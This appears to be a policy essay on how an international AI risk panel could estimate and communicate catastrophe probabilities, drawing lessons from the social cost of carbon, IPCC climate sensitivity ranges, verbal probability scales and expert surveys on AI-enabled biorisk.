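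In 2010 the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon noted that the IPCC "made no quantitative judgment" about very high equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). The group's four probability distributions for ECS had the same median and the same probability between 2 and 4.5 °C, yet the probability of an ECS above 6 °C ranged from 1 to 9 percent.

However, the disagreement about the tail hardly affected the main dollar value. In DICE, replacing Roe–Baker with any of the other curves lowered the average SCC by an eighth at most. The IPCC dropped its best estimate in 2013, and this was potentially more important, because choosing a median of 2 °C instead of 3 °C would have lowered the DICE average from about $34 to about $20.

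Missing information about the tail of a distribution matters most if the losses there are large and come soon enough to dominate the average loss. In the carbon models, discounting and slow warming kept tail losses from dominating. An AI catastrophe within the next decade or two would not have that delay, so this lesson applies more strongly to AI than to carbon.

### A fitted number can stay in use after the panel has moved on

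The working group set a preliminary goal of revisiting its values within two years. It updated the models in 2013 but kept the ECS curve. The government's interim values of February 2021 still depended partly on that curve, more than seven years after the IPCC replaced its 2007 statement.

But leaving the curve unchanged had advantages. Agencies could compare one rule with another, and the official value didn't jump with every new study. The old curve also ended up closer to the later evidence than a refit might have. In DICE, it gives an average SCC of about $36, compared with about $33 for the IPCC's 2021 range and about $20 for a curve with a median of 2 °C, which several studies favored in 2013. That was partly luck, because nobody in 2013 knew which way the evidence would go.

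An AI panel has less reason to expect such luck. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but testing soon showed that OpenAI's o3 model already had. Within months, an agency using the 0.3 percent figure would have had an estimate one-fifth as high as the experts' own answers implied.

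Readers could at least learn from the second estimate what to watch for. A panel could routinely state which test result or incident would make it revise a number.

Frequent revision can make risk estimates harder to compare over time. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) argues that governments need to compare risk levels from year to year to tell whether their policies work. If a panel changes its method and its estimate falls, readers won't know whether the risk itself has fallen. The panel could publish estimates from both the old and new methods for a year or two.

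### Agreement on one input leaves the others open

The Trump administration lowered the SCC from about $50 to about $1 without changing the ECS curve, by counting only damage in the United States and raising the discount rate to 7 percent. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds, in its main statistical analysis of published estimates, that discounting the future for its own sake by one more percentage point a year lowers the SCC by $112 per ton of carbon. That is about $31 per ton of carbon dioxide, more than the working group's central value in 2010.

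Arguably, a scientific panel was never supposed to settle such questions. Agreement on the science still narrows the dispute and makes it easier to see which input an official has changed. In 2020, for example, the California court that rejected the repeal of a methane rule could see that the Interior Department had switched from global to domestic damages. But agencies now leave the social cost of carbon out of most analyses, and a better ECS estimate would not have prevented that.

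Calculations about AI risk would depend on value judgments just as much as the social cost of carbon does. Officials would have to choose a value for each life, decide whether to count foreigners and future generations, and say how much growth they would give up for safety. A panel that published a probability could help by showing how the result changes with those choices, as long as it didn't present any of them as science.

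### How the probability of a catastrophe differs from climate sensitivity

A carbon tax changes how much carbon dioxide people emit, but it doesn't change ECS, the amount the planet warms when the concentration doubles. Scientists can estimate this physical quantity from recent warming, ancient climates and the physics of feedbacks. The feedback formula also partly explains why their uncertainty is skewed toward high values.

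An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't. No comparable formula links measurements to its probability, and waiting provides little evidence. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent. The first expects a 90 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second expects a 99 percent chance. If an observer initially thought both experts equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds to only 52 to 48 in favor of the second.

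The probability also depends on what people decide to do. The IPCC also avoids probabilities when a climate question depends on human choices. It publishes a range of emission scenarios without saying how likely each one is. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* surveyed 211 IPCC authors on their own views of what is likely. Most doubted that countries would meet the Paris targets, but they were more optimistic about reaching net zero emissions in the second half of the century. An AI panel that estimated the chance of a catastrophe would go further than the IPCC does on emissions.

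People may also react to the forecast. Suppose a panel warns of a 10 percent risk, governments respond with controls, and the risk falls to 2 percent. If nothing happens, critics will say the panel exaggerated, and the outcome can't prove them wrong. Smaller disasters can also prompt controls that reduce the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, if its capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. Forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would get that large, and some expected warning events to lead to protective mandates first.

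A panel can deal with part of this problem by stating its assumptions about policy. ECS already works this way, because it describes the warming that would occur if carbon dioxide doubled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks under two scenarios. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Under "pragmatic mitigations", five risks remained above 10 percent.

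Stating a policy scenario makes the question clearer but adds no evidence. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarize experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

### What "very unlikely" allows

The mean ECS of the working group's four fitted curves ranges from 3.07 to 3.50 °C, a difference of 14 percent. The means are this close because the IPCC's central value and range constrain all four curves. If an AI panel used the IPCC's scale and called a disaster with a loss of L "very unlikely," it would be giving the disaster a probability between 0 and 10 percent. The last column uses the earlier example of a disaster that kills a million people, with L at $10 trillion.

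| Probability the user picks | Expected loss | With L at $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 L | $1 trillion |
| 1% | 0.01 L | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.001 L | $10 billion |

All three rows fit the panel's wording, even though the value in the first row is a hundred times the value in the last. The user could choose an even lower value, because the term has no lower limit above zero.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since it sets an average against the probability of an extreme. The ECS curves also differ widely at the extremes. But a carbon analyst can rely on the middle of the distribution, where most of the damage occurs. When the risk is a single catastrophe, all of the expected loss comes from the extreme outcome.

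The working group's habit of using the limit of the IPCC's term would skew the result here too. It would turn "very unlikely" into 10 percent, the highest probability the term allows.

L can be as uncertain as the probability. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At the value used in the table, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. That implies an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion under the financial threshold, or at least $2.15 trillion under the threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

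### Why a baseline probability doesn't price a rule

The SCC is a difference: the damage with one more ton minus the damage without it. The working group intended it for rules with a small effect on global emissions, and declined to say whether it suited larger ones. An AI rule needs a difference too:

benefit = (probability without the rule − probability with it) × L

A 5 percent risk of catastrophe sets only an upper limit on a rule's benefit, which depends on how much the rule reduces that risk. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, a rule that halves the risk is worth 2.5 percent of L, and a rule that reduces it by a thousandth is worth 0.005 percent of L.

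The same distinction arises in climate economics. *Temperature variability implies greater economic damages from climate change* separates the SCC from the total cost of living with an unpredictable climate. That total can be large even if one more ton of carbon dioxide hardly changes it.

The biorisk study gives a more useful estimate because it shows how much safeguards would lower the risk. If AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the median expert puts the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 percent. That falls to 0.4 percent if AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1 trillion, this reduction of 0.85 percentage points is worth at least $8.5 billion a year. An official who multiplied the full 1.25 percent by $1 trillion would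 get $12.5 billion and overstate the benefit by almost half.

Even this estimate doesn't fit a rule that covers a single measure. The 0.4 percent applies to several measures together, so an agency that proposed only DNA screening would need another number. The earlier rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent also probably doesn't isolate the harm done by one capability, because an expert who learns that AI has matched top virologists will probably infer that AI has improved in other ways too.

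Another advantage of carbon is that a ton does the same damage whether it comes from a truck or a refrigerator factory, so one value works for every rule. AI risk has no such unit. A limit on open models and a screening law for DNA orders act on different dangers, so each would need its own estimate.

### Words, with or without numbers

A panel could report a risk in four ways: in words, in words with a note on how to convert them, as one or more experts' distributions, or through measurable quantities that another body turns into risk estimates. The following wordings and numbers are invented:

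| Option | What the panel might publish |
|---|---|
| Words only | "A catastrophe of this kind is very unlikely by 2035." |
| Words and a conversion note | The same sentence, followed by "(0.5 to 5 percent; where a calculation needs one value, use 2 percent)" |
| Several experts' estimates | "Eleven of us put the probability below 1 percent and seven above 10 percent, for these reasons." |
| Measurable quantities | "In a controlled trial, novices with AI completed the task twice as often." |

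Findings stated in words, without likelihoods, are the easiest for governments to agree on because they leave one less thing to bargain over. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) warns that involving policymakers in the drafting can dilute findings, particularly when a panel assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. It notes that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

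But readers understand words for probability very differently. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews studies of the IPCC's scale, all of which criticize using words alone. Some people even reverse the order of the terms. Readers also tend to overestimate low probabilities, so a panel that wrote "very unlikely" to reassure them might alarm them instead.

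Several writers want AI researchers to adopt the IPCC's approach. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS organize consensus reports, and points to the IPCC's standardized terms as an honest way to express disagreement. The Alignment Forum post *AIS terminology proposal* recommends the same terms for AI safety, with the number in parentheses each time.

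The numbers in parentheses matter because, according to the EFSA guidance, a separate conversion table only slightly improves readers' understanding. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four formats on 924 people, and only numbers in the text substantially improved the match between the intended meaning and what readers understood.

The choice of probability scale also matters. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with EFSA's. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so "very likely" covers everything from 90 to 100 percent, while EFSA's ranges don't overlap and its "very likely" stops at 95 percent. At the low end, EFSA's "very unlikely" means 5 to 10 percent, which would reduce the hundredfold spread in the table of expected losses to a factor of two. For catastrophic risks, a lower limit is the most useful thing a note can add. The Alignment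 Forum post concedes that the IPCC's terms can't distinguish among very small probabilities, and suggests using numbers for them.

A good note would also state whether the panel has already allowed for unknown errors, which the working group could not tell from the IPCC's statement. The IPCC also rates its "confidence" in some findings separately from their likelihood, which makes those findings harder to interpret. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) proposes a clearer relationship between the two ratings, partly so that analysts can use the findings in later models.

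A note is difficult because the panel has to agree on it. In 2007, IPCC authors couldn't agree on the probability of an ECS above 4.5 °C, which a note would have needed to include. An AI panel under pressure to agree might choose a range too wide to be useful.

### Socolow's proposal to publish the disagreement

Socolow offered a way around this in 2011. He urged the IPCC to describe high-consequence outcomes vividly, including poorly understood ones, and to tell readers where its authors disagreed. The panel could have reported that some authors put the probability of high values at 17 percent and others at 5 percent, and explained why, instead of writing that high values "cannot be excluded." He wanted the IPCC's guidance to treat silence about such outcomes as a choice that harms public debate. He also suggested expert elicitation, in which specialists answer precise numerical questions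 privately and anonymously.

Socolow examined 11 published distributions for ECS to show what readers were missing. Four put the chance of more than 4.5 °C between 22 and 28 percent, five put it between 3 and 9 percent, and the other two put it at 14 and 48 percent. The average of all 11 is between 15 and 20 percent, a range that contains none of the individual estimates. An analyst given only the average would not know that most of the estimates fall into two separate groups.

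The IPCC adopted part of Socolow's proposal in 2013, when it gave a probability for an ECS above 6 °C. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues complained in *Climate Endgame* that none of the IPCC's 14 special reports had covered catastrophic climate change, and called for one that did. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied the same year, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study such outcomes, but argued that IPCC reports already overemphasize some catastrophic scenarios. Their warning applies to Socolow's proposal too, because a vivid description without a probability can make a remote outcome seem likely.

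The case for publishing disagreement is stronger for AI because experts disagree so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates from effectively zero to 99 percent. It also finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which may explain part of the disagreement. A mean or median alone would hide how far apart the experts are. If nine experts say 0.1 percent and one says 50 percent, the mean is 5.1 percent and the median is 0.1 percent.

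The result depends on whom the panel asks, which is an obvious weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean probability of 50.5 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment before the event. AI researchers gave 16.2 percent in answer to a similar question in 2023. An audience that chose to attend is a poor basis for regulation, but selection also affects panels of experts, where it is harder to see. Officials could also pick whichever camp suits them.

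A full distribution for ECS shows how probable each temperature is, but for an event that either happens or doesn't, it reduces to a single probability. To give more than that, a panel would need to estimate a quantity, such as deaths or financial losses. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts can also express uncertainty without probabilities, and that policymakers need not ask only for probabilities. That suits a panel whose members have opinions but little data, although it doesn't give cost-benefit analysts the average they need.

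### Measurable quantities and a second body

A panel could also report what researchers can measure and leave the catastrophe estimate to someone else. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test how much access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. A panel could report the measured improvement, and a second body could publish the resulting estimate of outbreak risk.

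This arrangement keeps the measurement separate from the judgment, so if a new trial finds a different improvement, the second body can update its estimate without reopening every other question. Such evidence can also reduce disagreement. The forecasters' estimates fell into a notably narrower range after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

Published proposals divide the work in similar ways. Pouget and colleagues recommend a broad UN assessment that involves governments, and a faster annual report on advanced AI led mainly by independent scientists. In one of The Global Observatory's options, the UN collects data and national bodies analyze them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of several independent risk models with a separate body to combine their results. They also expected AI developers to press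 for low estimates of their systems' risks, much as some governments have done at the IPCC.

The carbon case is a warning about this option because it used the same arrangement. The IPCC assessed a physical quantity, and a separate working group turned it into an estimate of harm. The working group made most of the choices that later caused trouble, and its members included agencies that wrote the rules. Independent specialists would have less of a conflict of interest, but they would still have to make the same choices.

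The panel also has to measure the right thing. The IPCC had reported ECS for decades before the National Academies concluded that the transient climate response was more useful for the SCC. An AI risk panel could make a similar mistake with test scores, which are easy to track but may be poor evidence of real-world harm. Much of the relevant data belongs to AI companies, which may not share it.

Finally, some risks have no good measurement. A laboratory trial can test an important part of the path to a human-made epidemic, but no trial comes as close to testing a permanent loss of control over AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components and reports that nobody has yet asked experts to estimate them. A panel could commission such a survey and publish the experts' reasons with their estimates. Officials would then at least know which component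 the experts disagreed about.
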